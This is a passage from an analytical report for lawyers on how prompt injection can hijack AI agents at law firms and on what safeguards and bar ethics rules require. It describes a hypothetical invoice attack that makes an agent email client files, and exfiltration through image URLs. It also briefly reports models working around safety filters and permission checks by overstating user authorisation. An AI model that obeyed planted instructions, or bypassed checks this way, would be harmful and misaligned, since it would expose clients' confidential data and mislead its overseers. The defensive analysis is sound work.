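The formula is right, but its assumptions, such as independence between attempts, fit the evidence badly. With probes on, the first version of Shade succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 in coding. If those attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, 200 attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 98% of scenarios, or 39 out of 40, but Shade succeeded in only 18.

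Earlier models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate within a hundred would be about 99%. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked Opus 4.6 in computer use 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If those attempts were independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth.

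Successes cluster because some set-ups are easy to attack and others are very hard. If 100 firms each face 10,000 attacks, the attacks might have no chance of working at 99 firms and a 1% chance each at the remaining one. The average success rate would be 0.01%, as in LLRX's example, but about one firm would be expected to lose data, rather than the 63 expected if every firm faced that average rate. The one vulnerable firm would be almost certain to lose data. Since a firm can't tell from a published average whether its own set-up is easy to attack, it needs to test its agent with hostile documents.

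The other assumption is a steady stream of attacks. In the formula, *n* counts only attacks, and most documents a firm receives are harmless. If one document in a thousand were hostile, 10,000 documents would contain ten attacks. At a 0.01% success rate, the risk that at least one would succeed is about 0.1%. The firm would have to process ten million documents for that risk to reach 63%. LLRX concedes that no firm can know in advance how many hostile documents it will receive.

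Attacks are also unlikely to be evenly spaced. A small firm might see none for years and then several in a month, when it takes on a case that somebody badly wants to win. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, but anyone who can buy the same legal product can test attacks on their own copy until one works, then send the firm a single email. For that email, *p* could be far higher than any published average.

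In the browsing test, Fable 5.1 with its full safeguards withstood all 1,100 attempts, but this doesn't establish an attack success rate as low as 0.01%. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if *n* independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 0.27%. It could be even higher because the attempts came from only 110 scenarios and so may not be independent. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent attempts without a success.

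The 63% figure is best read as a warning about how quickly small risks add up, not as an estimate of any particular firm's risk, which could be close to zero or close to certain.

### Limiting what the agent can read

Least privilege means giving a system only the access and powers its task needs. For a law firm, the most useful form is separation by matter. The agent receives a temporary credential for one matter, and the document system refuses every request for anything else, so a hijacked agent won't get another client's records. Many firms already have software that keeps particular lawyers out of particular files, and they can often apply the same barriers to an agent.

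The choice of matter has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control. If the agent reads the matter number on an invoice and then opens that matter, whoever wrote the invoice has chosen which client's files are at risk. A bookkeeper could select the matter, or the software could look it up in the firm's own list of which suppliers work on which matters.

Separation by matter also doesn't protect the other documents in the same matter. An agent that checks an expert's bill might need the expert's engagement letter and the agreed budget, but it doesn't need the settlement memo. Limiting the agent to the documents it needs takes work, because most firms file documents by case and not by how much harm their release would do.

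Limiting an agent to one client's files can make it much less useful. Lawyers like agents that can find clauses the firm drafted for other clients, and a firm has to search across clients to check for conflicts of interest. One compromise is to keep a separate library of precedents, with client information removed, for general searches. Another is to let an agent search everything but give it no way to send anything out.

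The document system must enforce these limits, because a written instruction to stay within one matter is only more text in the model's input. Models can exceed their limits even without an attacker. While using Fable 5.1 and its sibling Mythos 5.1 internally, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

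### Controlling what leaves the firm

Mail software can restrict an agent to a list of approved recipients. This blocks email to any other address, even if planted text has completely taken over the model. The firm has to maintain the list, and the agent can't email new suppliers until someone adds them. The list fails if the agent can add to it, an approved supplier is dishonest, or a criminal has taken over the supplier's mailbox.

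Data can also leave through channels other than email, so the chat window has to stop loading images from outside addresses, and the agent's web access needs its own limits. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data out through a Microsoft service on the list of approved sites. A shorter list is safer, and the firm or its vendor needs to know what data each service on it can send elsewhere.

Alternatively, the agent can draft messages for a person to send. LLRX recommends banning autonomous sending and deletion, and requiring "meaningful human approval for consequential actions". A bookkeeper who sees a settlement memo attached to a reply about an invoice has a good chance of stopping it. This safeguard slows work down, since messages drafted overnight would have to wait until morning for someone to review them.

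Human approval becomes less reliable with habit. A bookkeeper who approves 40 messages a day will approve about 10,000 in a year of 250 working days. If one of those is a theft, it will probably appear after a long run of harmless ones, when clicking "approve" has become automatic. Requiring approval for every message can therefore protect less than requiring it for a few. The software could send routine replies without attachments to known suppliers automatically, and ask for approval only when a message goes to a new address or carries a client document.

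What approvers see matters as much as how often they are asked to approve something. A hijacked model can describe an email that leaks client data as "payment confirmation", so ordinary software, rather than the model, should build the approval screen from the message itself. The screen should show the full address, the name of each attachment and the matter it came from.

Anthropic's "auto mode" hands some of this checking to software, which doesn't get bored. It combines the probes on incoming text with a second classifier that blocks dangerous-looking actions, so an attack has to get past both. In the browsing test, this reduced Fable 5.1's failures from 29 in 1,100 attempts to none. But the testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and an attacker who practised against auto mode might do better.

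### Keeping planted text from choosing actions

A more thorough approach changes the order in which the agent works. An ordinary agent decides what to do next after reading the document. A safer design fixes the plan first:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes the list of steps. It never reads the invoice.
2. A second model reads the invoice but has no tools. It can only fill in blanks, such as the amount and the due date.
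3. Ordinary software checks that each blank has the right form and carries out the steps.

A hidden instruction to search for settlement memos reaches only the second model, which cannot run searches. At worst, that model fills in a blank with false information.

This design reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces a system of this type called CaMeL, which also tracks where each piece of data came from and applies rules about where it may go. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

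The loss would probably be small for invoices, which follow a routine, and larger for work where the next step depends on what the document says. If a lawyer asks an agent to do whatever a letter from the court requires, the agent cannot fix its plan before reading the letter. The design also does not stop false data. A forged invoice can give the criminal's valid account number where the agent expects the supplier's, so the firm still needs to check new payment details by telephone.

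### Logs

A log helps a firm find out what happened, though it doesn't prevent an attack by itself. A useful log records, in order, which document the agent was reading, each search it ran, each file it opened and each message or web request it sent. Without a record linking the two, a search triggered by a malicious invoice looks like any other search.

A person or a program also has to review the log. Every action in the invoice example used valid permissions, so an alert for failed logins would not have gone off. A better alert is triggered by behaviour that doesn't fit the job, such as a billing task that opens medical records. If the firm also briefly delays outgoing email, such an alert could stop a theft, provided somebody responds before the delay ends.

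The agent must not be able to edit or delete its own log. LLRX's sample attack is an instruction for the agent to search a mailbox, send out the results and then delete the working files. But detailed logs often contain client information, so they become another store that the firm has to protect.

### What the security agencies advise

On 1 May 2026 the cyber agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the partners' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents. According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted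 access to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Read literally, that rules out most of what a law firm would want an agent for, since client files are almost always sensitive. The passage LLRX quotes recommends a more gradual approach, in which organisations start with clearly defined low-risk tasks, keep reassessing, and put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature. A firm following it might begin with an agent that tracks public court deadlines, then let it handle invoices without access to case files.

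Some vendor advice is just as cautious. LLRX quotes a warning that "strongly" advises users of Anthropic's Cowork product against using the company's browser agent for anything involving sensitive information. LLRX concludes that today's agents, as commonly used, are often too risky for sensitive legal matters. That seems right for an agent that reads outsiders' documents, searches every matter and sends email freely, but less so for one that is confined to a single matter and can only prepare drafts.

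In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to grow and advises organisations to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". A law firm's records would include its own test results and its reasons for each permission it gave an agent.

### The invoice example again

In the invoice example, a fake expert's bill led the firm's agent to email out Client A's settlement memo and Client B's medical records. We assume that the bill named A's lawsuit, since a forger would probably include it to make the bill look genuine. We also assume that each safeguard below is the only one in place.

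| Safeguard | A's settlement memo | B's medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for hidden text | Safe from white type, exposed if the attacker writes in plain view | The same |
| A model trained to resist | Usually safe | Usually safe |
| Access only to the matter named on the bill | Exposed | Safe |
| Access only to billing records | Safe | Safe |
| Email only to registered suppliers | Safe unless the attacker controls a registered address | The same |
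| A person approves every email | Depends on how carefully that person looks | The same |
| A plan fixed before the agent reads the bill | Safe | Safe |
| Logs | Exposed, but the firm may find out sooner | The same |

Limiting the agent to billing records would have hindered this firm's work very little, because paying an expert doesn't require reading the client's strategy. A list of registered suppliers would have been a second safeguard in case someone had misfiled a memo among the bills. The fake expert would not have been on the list, so the agent could not have replied to the bill until a person had checked who sent it.

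## What do bar authorities require of lawyers who use agents?

Bar authorities mostly apply the existing duties of competence and supervision to agents instead of writing new rules. In 2026 several explained what those duties mean for systems that can act on their own. The State Bar of California went furthest, telling lawyers not to let an agent send client information out of the firm without safeguards and human review. Neither California's guidance nor the 2026 documents from Alabama, Oregon, Colorado and Rhode Island name prompt injection, so it is debatable whether a competent lawyer has to know about it.

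### Competence as the baseline

Model Rule 1.1 requires competent representation. Comment 8 extends this to technology, so lawyers should keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology", as quoted in the Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026).

Some states have gone further in their own Comments. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for a July meeting of its committee on conduct rules reprints two examples. Colorado's Comment 9 lists ten other rules that can apply when a lawyer uses AI, and adds that relying on technology does not reduce a lawyer's duty to exercise independent judgment. Rhode Island's highest court amended its Comment in June 2026 to cover "existing and developing technology".

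The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 applied these duties to generative AI in July 2024, and state bars still use it as their starting point. According to the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), the ABA expects lawyers to have a reasonable grasp of what a tool can and cannot do, its known weaknesses and risks, and how its answers might go wrong, but not to become AI engineers. A lawyer who submits AI-generated work without checking it can violate both Rule 1.1 and Rule 3.3, which requires candour towards courts. Opinion 512 also requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from users' input.

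Other bars have reached much the same position. A 2025 Alaska Bar Association opinion listed similar conclusions from Texas, North Carolina, Missouri, the District of Columbia, Kentucky and Florida. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion 202505* (2025) states that lawyers must understand the technology they use in practice.

Most of this guidance assumes that a tool produces text and a lawyer reads it before anyone relies on it. Internet For Lawyers (2026), which keeps a list of state bar guidance, says the guidance focuses on AI that reviews and drafts documents, and that checking the output is a common theme. Checking the output would not have stopped the theft in the invoice example.

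Some critics think existing bar guidance is unreliable even for chatbots. The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) calls recent guidance from both bodies incomplete, imprecise or incorrect. A lawyer who follows an advisory opinion has no guarantee that a disciplinary authority will agree with it.

### California's guidance on agents

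In its August 2025 letter, the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar to address agents specifically. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) report in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* that a working group of the State Bar's Committee on Professional Responsibility and Conduct watched live demonstrations of agents and then revised the bar's 2023 guidance. The most substantive addition was a new section on agents. The guidance is advisory, so "must" reflects the committee's view of what the existing rules already require.

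The State Bar of California divides competence into two duties. Before deploying a system, a lawyer must reasonably understand its capabilities, data sources, limitations and material risks. While using it, the lawyer must keep exercising independent judgment about its output. With an agent, the first duty includes knowing how much the agent can do alone, when it may act without a prompt, which data it can reach and what safeguards it has. Lawyers must also reassess a system periodically and when they give it a new kind of task. A firm that approved an agent for drafting letters would therefore have to reassess it before connecting it to the billing inbox.

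Lawyers have to be more diligent when an AI tool has more access to data and more autonomy. The State Bar distinguishes a stand-alone tool, a tool connected to other applications and data, and an autonomous agent with continuing access. Software updates can turn the first kind of product into the third without changing its name. A lawyer who checked an AI research assistant two years ago, when it could only answer questions, has to check it again if it can now read the firm's email.

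The State Bar adds that reasonable efforts require "more than reliance on generalized marketing assurances". A lawyer might need to read the terms of use, the privacy policy and the vendor's technical documents, and in some cases consult an IT or cybersecurity specialist.

Lawyers must "carefully evaluate and limit" what an agent can reach in the firm's systems, and must monitor it. The State Bar doesn't prescribe a method. Confining the agent to one matter, or to billing records, could satisfy this requirement. The firm in the invoice example probably couldn't satisfy it, because its billing agent could search every client's file.

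In its strictest passage, the State Bar says a lawyer must not deploy an agent in a way that permits "autonomous external transmission of client information" without appropriate safeguards and human review. This includes automated communications, filings and data transfers. Because both are required, a lawyer who limits an agent to a list of approved recipients still needs human review.

The guidance doesn't specify whether a person must review every message or may approve a type of message in advance. On the strict reading, even a routine reply to a supplier needs approval, because it can reveal that the firm hired a particular expert for a particular client, which is client information. On the looser reading, a partner could approve a fixed reply once and let the agent send it. The strict reading seems closer to the wording. A firm that prefers the looser one should at least ensure that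 automated messages cannot include client documents or text the model has written freely.

"Data transfers" also covers more than email. EchoLeak and SearchLeak took data out of Microsoft's assistant by putting it in the web address of an image. A lawyer who switched off an agent's email but let its chat window load outside images could still unknowingly deploy a system that permits autonomous transmission.

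Under the guidance, managing lawyers should set clear policies on agents and train staff to use tools that work with little real-time human direction. Junior lawyers must not follow a supervisor's direction to use an agent if doing so would violate their own duties. An associate who notices that the firm's agent can open every client's file therefore can't rely on a partner's approval alone. Model Rule 5.2 does, however, protect a junior lawyer who follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty.

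Lawyers must also consider telling clients how they intend to use AI, and must follow a client's instructions restricting it. If one client refuses to let AI process its documents, a firm whose agent searches all its files needs a technical barrier around that client's files, because a note in the file would not stop the agent.

### Alabama, Oregon, Colorado and Rhode Island

The Alabama State Bar illustrates the difference between generative and agentic tools with a discovery response, a party's formal answer to the other side's requests for information. A generative tool drafts the response when a lawyer asks. Without further input, an agent might draft it when it detects a new file, email it to the client, add the deadline to the calendar and update the case system.

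The Alabama State Bar recommends a "documented human review checkpoint before any action" an agent takes. Read literally, this covers even searches and calendar entries, which would leave the agent very little to do alone. A more workable reading requires review only before actions that send something outside the firm or are hard to undo. The opinion also recommends that firms define in writing which tasks an agent may perform autonomously and regularly audit its activity logs. These are "best practices", so a lawyer who departs from one has not automatically broken a rule, but a disciplinary authority could well use them to judge what a reasonable lawyer would have done.

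The opinion also reprints ten "commandments" for legal agents by Steven Cordero of the law firm Akerman. Under the first, an agent "shall only accept prompts from the attorney". An agent that reliably obeyed this rule would be immune to prompt injection, because it would not accept instructions contained in an invoice. But a language model cannot reliably tell the attorney's request from the text of the invoice. Following Cordero, the Alabama State Bar warns that building such principles into an agent won't by itself ensure that it complies.

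In February 2026, the Oregon State Bar addressed a narrower question, whether lawyers may use chatbots on their websites for marketing and taking on clients, and answered "Yes, qualified." It considers chatbots that use agents riskier than those that don't. For example, an agent given the goal of turning a visitor into a client might send an engagement letter without telling the lawyer, and the visitor could reasonably conclude that they now have a lawyer. The bar thinks it "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for autonomous actions, which is much milder than California's prohibition.

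The opinion does not discuss data theft, but a website agent is an obvious target. Anyone can message it, so an attacker would not need to plant a document. In the Oregon State Bar's example, one part of the system drafts engagement letters and another adds information to the firm's client management software. If the agent could also read the other records in that software and send the letters, it would meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

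The most practical advice on design comes from a Colorado Bar Association task force, whose report the Colorado Supreme Court committee received in July 2026. The report recommends what guidance the association should give its members, so it has even less authority than an ethics opinion. The task force is concerned about "the combination of broad permissions, limited supervision, and weak guardrails", but it does not oppose agents themselves. It recommends limited access, human approval gates, logging, monitoring and masking sensitive data.

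The task force also noticed a danger that the other bodies don't mention. A compromised agent can act with the firm's "apparent authority" because its messages come from the firm's real accounts. In the invoice example, the hidden text could have included an instruction to email Client A and ask for the rest of its financial records. Client A would have had no reason to doubt a request from its lawyers' address.

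The task force found that small firms may gain the most from these tools and also face the greatest exposure, because the safest products are often too expensive for them. It advises them to avoid set-ups they cannot supervise. This suggests that the agent in the invoice example had too much power if nobody at the ten-lawyer firm could read its log and recognise a search unrelated to billing.

Rhode Island's highest court issued interim guidelines on generative AI along with its amended Comment, but stated that the guidelines do not have the force of law. Under the guidelines, a firm that screens a lawyer from a matter because of a conflict of interest must make sure that its AI tools do not give that lawyer access to the screened information. A firm-wide agent that answers any lawyer's question from any file would defeat the screen even if nobody attacked it.

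### Choosing a vendor as an ethical duty

Bar authorities treat choosing an AI product as part of a lawyer's professional duties. The Alabama State Bar says that selecting a tool without evaluating its accuracy or data-retention policies may breach the duty of competence. On that view, a lawyer could fail in that duty before any client information has leaked.

The Oregon State Bar extends the duty to cover companies the lawyer has never dealt with. A chatbot company may build its product on another business's software or connect it to other services, so client information can reach companies that the chatbot company's policies do not mention. Lawyers should therefore investigate the underlying products too. This applies to any legal product that runs on another company's general-purpose model. The model may also change from one request to the next, as it did in Anthropic's September tests.

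The Colorado task force warns lawyers not to treat a well-known brand as proof of safety. It suggests asking whether the vendor trains models on client data, how long it keeps the data, who can see it, which subcontractors are involved and what controls the firm's administrator has. The Rhode Island guidelines add the questions of whether the vendor's confidentiality promises are enforceable, whether it must tell the lawyer about a breach and whether it keeps the data after the service ends.

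Most of these questions would suit a cloud storage company equally well, because they concern what the vendor does with client data. They matter, but a vendor could answer all of them perfectly and still sell an agent that emails files to whoever wrote the last invoice. A firm buying an agent should also ask:

- How often do planted instructions succeed against the whole product, as opposed to the model alone?
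- Which other models can process the firm's documents, and when?
- Can the firm confine the agent to one matter or one type of record, with the document system enforcing the limit?
- Through which channels can data leave, including pictures and web requests, and can the firm close each one?
- Does the log link each search and message to the document the agent was reading at the time?

None of the bar documents sets out this list. The closest they come is the Alabama State Bar's advice to ask vendors about safeguards and audit trails before deploying an agent, and the Rhode Island guidelines' advice to learn about a tool's security defences.

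A small firm may not get useful answers from a vendor, since it usually has to accept standard terms and cannot test a product in depth. The Colorado task force acknowledges this and suggests choosing products with strong default protections or hiring an outside company to manage the firm's technology. If a vendor won't explain how its agent handles planted instructions, a small firm can still reduce the risk by giving the agent less access.

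### Proposed changes to the rules

California is also considering changes to the Comments on six rules. The committee published a first draft in March 2026 and a revised draft in June (State Bar of California, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Rule | First draft, March 2026 | Revised draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Competence | Independently review and verify any output, using professional judgment | Use professional judgment over all aspects of the technology's use, including inputs and outputs |
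| 1.4 Communication | Inform the client when technology poses a significant risk or materially affects the scope, cost, manner or decisions of the representation | Evaluate throughout the representation what the client needs to know, with no fixed trigger |
| 1.6 Confidentiality | "Reveal" includes exposing information to a system if this creates a material risk of improper use | The risk must be "substantial", considering data retention, model training, security and unauthorised access |
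| 3.3 Candour to courts | Verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | No change |
| 5.1 Managing lawyers | Make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI | No change |
| 5.3 Nonlawyer assistants | Instruct and supervise assistants in their use of technology, including AI | No change |

The addition of "inputs" to the Comment on Rule 1.1 could matter a good deal for lawyers who use agents. The first draft fits the invoice example badly because the agent's summary was correct. Under the revised draft, a client could argue that the invoice was an input and that the firm used no judgment in letting the agent read it. Judge Spader made a similar point in the Connecticut hidden-text case when he wrote that lawyers must review what they feed into AI systems. The committee may have meant only what lawyers themselves type or upload, but the wording is broad enough to cover incoming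 documents.

Under the proposed Comment on Rule 1.6, a lawyer could count as revealing information as soon as they connect client files to an insecure agent, even if nobody ever steals the files.

Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, argued that the phrase "all aspects" was too broad because a lawyer might read it as a duty to reconstruct hidden computations that nobody can inspect. But a lawyer who checked only the final result would miss what an autonomous system did along the way. Morris proposed limiting the duty to material aspects, expressly including actions the technology takes, and matching the level of review to the risk. This would suit agents better than the committee's text, which mentions inputs and outputs but not actions such as sending an email.

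Morris also asked the committee to specify when a lawyer must tell a client about AI use. The proposal would require disclosure when AI use poses a significant risk to the client's interests or materially affects the representation, a standard close to the one the committee removed after the first round.

All six changes were still proposals when the second comment period closed on 6 August 2026. Mohebbi and Brewer explain that the committee would take them to the State Bar's trustees and that any change would ultimately need the California Supreme Court's approval. The changes are not binding until the court approves them, and even then they will explain the rules without adding to them.

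The package of ABA amendments that the Colorado committee reviewed in July had no comparable proposal. Its seven resolutions for the ABA's House of Delegates would all change Comments, on subjects such as fees, online reviews and prosecutors' duties. None mentioned AI or touched Rules 1.1, 5.1 or 5.3. One could still affect a firm whose agent leaks files, because it would add a Comment to Rule 1.4 that a lawyer should promptly tell a current client about a material error.

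### Whom or what does the lawyer supervise?

Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the conduct of nonlawyers they employ, retain or work with is compatible with the lawyers' own duties. The rule fits AI agents awkwardly because it refers to "the person's conduct" and an agent is not a person. Bar authorities have dealt with this in different ways.

The Alabama State Bar treats AI as a nonlawyer assistant, which lawyers should supervise much as they supervise paralegals and law clerks. This comparison helps because lawyers already know that they should define an assistant's tasks, check the work and answer for mistakes. But it is misleading about trust. A partner reasonably gives a paralegal more freedom after six months of good work, because past conduct is some evidence of character. An agent's clean record is much weaker evidence of how it will behave, since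 a hijacking depends on what is in the next document. An agent that has processed 5,000 invoices properly could still send out a client's file when it reads the next one.

The Oregon State Bar's opinion may require lawyers to supervise the vendor, rather than treat the agent itself as an assistant. *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), a post on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, NWSidebar, interprets it this way. This reading fits the text of Rule 5.3 better, because a vendor is a business that the lawyer retains. But the firm, not the vendor, decides which files and mailboxes to connect. In the invoice example, the vendor might have kept all its promises while the firm gave the agent access to all its matters.

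NWSidebar's reading also doesn't account for the whole opinion. The Oregon State Bar recommends that a lawyer approve a chatbot's autonomous actions, and it bases this on the lawyer's supervisory responsibilities under the same rule. Approving those actions amounts to supervising the tool, however the law classifies it.

The State Bar of California says in a footnote that the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents", so the duty applies whether or not software counts as a person. It also covers sole practitioners who build an agent at home instead of buying a finished product from a vendor, as the Colorado task force reports that some already do. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 still govern the people who work with the agent, through policies and training.

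California's approach has the fewest gaps, but one remains because competence is a duty each lawyer owes individually in representing a client. In the invoice example, Client A's lawyer may never have used the billing agent or known what it could search. It would be harsh to call that lawyer incompetent because of a colleague's settings. The partners who run the firm are more naturally responsible, since Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require them to have suitable measures in place.

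Morris argues that the current proposals on Rules 5.1 and 5.3 "regulate people who use systems" without describing controls for systems that act. Morris would have the Comments let individual lawyers rely on tools and controls the firm has approved unless they see warning signs. The Comments would make managing lawyers or a designated committee responsible for vendor checks, configuration, access, training and monitoring. This seems fair, since an associate often can't see an agent's permissions, let alone change them.

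None of these approaches makes a lawyer automatically responsible for everything an agent does. Under Rule 5.3(c), a lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct only if the lawyer ordered it, knowingly approved it or, as a manager or direct supervisor, learned of it in time to limit the harm and failed to act. In the invoice example, nobody at the firm knew about the email. Even if the agent counts as an assistant, a disciplinary authority would still have to decide whether the partners made reasonable efforts to control it. It would probably cite Rules 1.1, 5.1 and 5.3 together without deciding whether the agent is an assistant.

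### Must a competent lawyer know about prompt injection?

The Colorado task force comes closest to naming the attack. It warns that an agent may be "compromised or misdirected" and recommends OWASP's list of risks, whose first entry is prompt injection. A lawyer who read only the task force's report, however, would not learn that an ordinary PDF can redirect an agent.

A lawyer charged with incompetence after an agent was hijacked could cite the Alabama State Bar's checklist in defence. The checklist includes confirming that the firm has approved the tool, reading its data-retention policy, removing client names from prompts and verifying every citation, but not checking whether an incoming document might contain instructions to the agent. The ABA's standard does not demand technical expertise either, and it would look unfair to discipline a lawyer for missing a risk that the bar's own committee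 had left out. So far, regulators have focused on other problems. In April 2026 the State Bar of California publicised three disciplinary matters over the misuse of AI, which Mohebbi and Brewer describe as involving fabricated authorities in court filings.

The stronger argument is that the general duty of competence covers prompt injection, though no disciplinary body appears to have decided the point. Conduct rules state duties in general terms and leave lawyers to keep up with particular dangers. Comment 8 does not mention phishing, in which criminals use deceptive emails to steal passwords, but few people would call a lawyer who had never heard of it competent to handle client email. The State Bar of California expects lawyers who use agents to understand the agents' "common failure modes", and prompt injection is among the best documented of these.

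The date a lawyer connected the agent also matters. In early 2025, before EchoLeak became public, a lawyer could plausibly have said that mainly specialists knew of the danger. That became much harder to say during 2026. The Five Eyes agencies published their guidance on agents in May. In June, LLRX's *Prompt Injection* (2026), written for lawyers, described the attack as one of the biggest vulnerabilities of agents and contrasted it with invented citations, a risk most lawyers already understand. Judge Spader's ruling followed in August.

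A lawyer needs to know that any document from outside the firm might redirect an agent that reads it, and that the damage then depends on what the agent can open and where it can send information. The lawyer does not need to know how attackers hide text or how developers train models to resist it.

A California lawyer who had never heard of prompt injection might still have prevented the theft in the invoice example. The State Bar's guidance would have led the lawyer to limit the agent's access and have a person review its emails. But a lawyer who thinks wrong answers are the only danger would have no reason to check whether the chat window loads external images, or to stop the agent from writing its own description of each email for the bookkeeper to approve.

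## If an agent leaks client files, has the lawyer broken the duty of confidentiality?

Under the Model Rules, a leak is not by itself a breach. A lawyer who made reasonable efforts to prevent it has complied with Rule 1.6(c), however much the agent sent out. Most of the argument would therefore be about what the firm had allowed the agent to do. A firm would struggle to defend letting its billing agent search every client's file and email anyone, but could probably defend an agent confined to billing records. Nobody can be certain, because the existing opinions on leaks deal with stolen laptops, hackers and phishing.

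### Revealing information and failing to protect it

Rule 1.6(c) requires only reasonable efforts to prevent a leak, so a careful firm would rather be charged under it than under Rule 1.6(a), which bans revealing client information and doesn't mention effort.

A disciplinary authority could make a respectable case that the lawyer violated paragraph (a). The firm's own agent sent the files from the firm's account, using permissions the firm had granted. Unlike the District of Columbia's version, the Model Rule does not require the lawyer to have revealed the information knowingly. Comment 18 excuses a leak if the lawyer made reasonable efforts, but only under paragraph (c).

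This reading leaves paragraph (c) with almost no effect. Every accidental disclosure puts client information in front of someone who should not have it, so paragraph (a) would prohibit all of them, however careful the lawyer was. A lawyer who satisfied paragraph (c) would still have broken the rule, and the excuse in Comment 18 would be worthless. It is more sensible to read "reveal" as covering what a lawyer decides to disclose, and paragraph (c) as covering what gets out against the lawyer's wishes.

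In the invoice example, the firm chooses to let a vendor's system process its files, so paragraph (a) governs that step and the firm needs implied permission or consent. The hijacked agent then emails two clients' documents to a stranger. Nobody at the firm chose to do that, so paragraph (c) governs it.

*Cybersecurity for Attorneys*, published by the State Bar of Michigan, divides paragraph (c) into inadvertent disclosure, such as an email to the wrong recipient, and unauthorised access by hackers, malware or insiders. The agent's email looks like both, because it went from the firm's account to the wrong person and an outsider engineered it. The standard is reasonable efforts in either case, so the category shouldn't change the outcome.

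California may change what counts as a breach, because under its draft Comment on Rule 1.6, connecting client files to an insecure agent could amount to revealing them. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) described the June revision as raising the threshold for violations, so the question would be whether the agent posed a substantial risk. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists another comment period on the AI amendments, open until 12 January 2027.

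### What counts as reasonable efforts

Comment 18 gives five factors for judging a lawyer's efforts, and others may count too:

- how sensitive the information is
- how likely a disclosure is without additional safeguards
- what those safeguards would cost
- how difficult they would be to put in place
- how far they would hamper the lawyer's work for clients

A client may insist on more protection than the rule requires, or may give informed consent to less.

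Leben, a law professor and former appeals judge, calls this a residual-risk rule in *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession*, meaning that the lawyer must reduce the risk to a reasonable level but doesn't have to eliminate it. He also points out that the second factor concerns how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk, not whether the technology is risky in general. For the billing agent, the useful questions are how much safer the clients would have been if the firm had restricted it to billing records, and what that would have cost.

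The ABA's ethics committee applied the standard to electronic communication in Formal Opinion 477R (2017). It declined to prescribe particular security measures and told lawyers to work out what each situation requires, with cost as one factor. According to Leben, the committee recognised that stronger security may not be easily available or affordable, and that the lawyer may then need the client's informed consent to the measures and their effect on the bill.

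A year later, in the ABA's *Formal Opinion 483*, the committee applied the same standard to data breaches. It noted that law enforcement officials divide businesses into those that have been hacked and those that will be. The committee is therefore unlikely to think that every successful attack proves a lawyer was careless.

The "reasonable" standard still requires specific steps. *Formal Opinion No. 2020-203* (State Bar of California, 2020) repeats the ABA's description of it as a process of assessing the risks, choosing measures that respond to them, verifying that the measures work, and keeping them up to date. The firm in the invoice example would have to show that somebody asked what a hostile invoice could make the agent do, changed the agent's permissions accordingly, tested the result, and looked again when the vendor updated the product. The firm couldn't show any of this with a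 general security policy that predates the agent.

### Does only the result matter?

California's statute gives the best support for the view that a leak alone breaks the duty. Section 6068(e)(1) of the Business and Professions Code, reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Rule 3-100 Confidential Information of a Client*, requires a lawyer to keep a client's confidence "inviolate" and "at every peril to himself or herself to preserve the secrets" of the client. California's Rule 1.6 also lacks the Model Rule's paragraph on reasonable efforts. Taken literally, the statute means that a lawyer whose agent emails out a client's secret has broken the duty, no matter how careful the lawyer was.

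The State Bar of California does not read the statute literally. In a 2020 opinion, it concluded that the statute and the rules together require reasonable efforts and do not create strict liability, which is liability without fault. Borrowing the ABA's words, it said a lawyer need not be "invulnerable or impenetrable".

One of the opinion's scenarios resembles the invoice example. A receptionist at a four-member firm opens an attachment to an email that seems to come from the firm's IT provider, and ransomware locks the firm's computers. The firm later determines that nobody accessed client information, so the scenario doesn't show how the committee would have treated a theft. But the committee says lawyers must understand and guard against phishing, which would be pointless if taking care had no bearing on whether they broke the duty. The opinion is advisory, and a court could read the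 statute's old, severe wording more strictly than the State Bar does.

Judging by results also has a practical drawback, because it would clear a firm that was just lucky. If two firms give their billing agents the same excessive access, both have failed to make reasonable efforts under paragraph (c), even if only one receives a malicious invoice. The regulator can find that they failed before any theft occurs.

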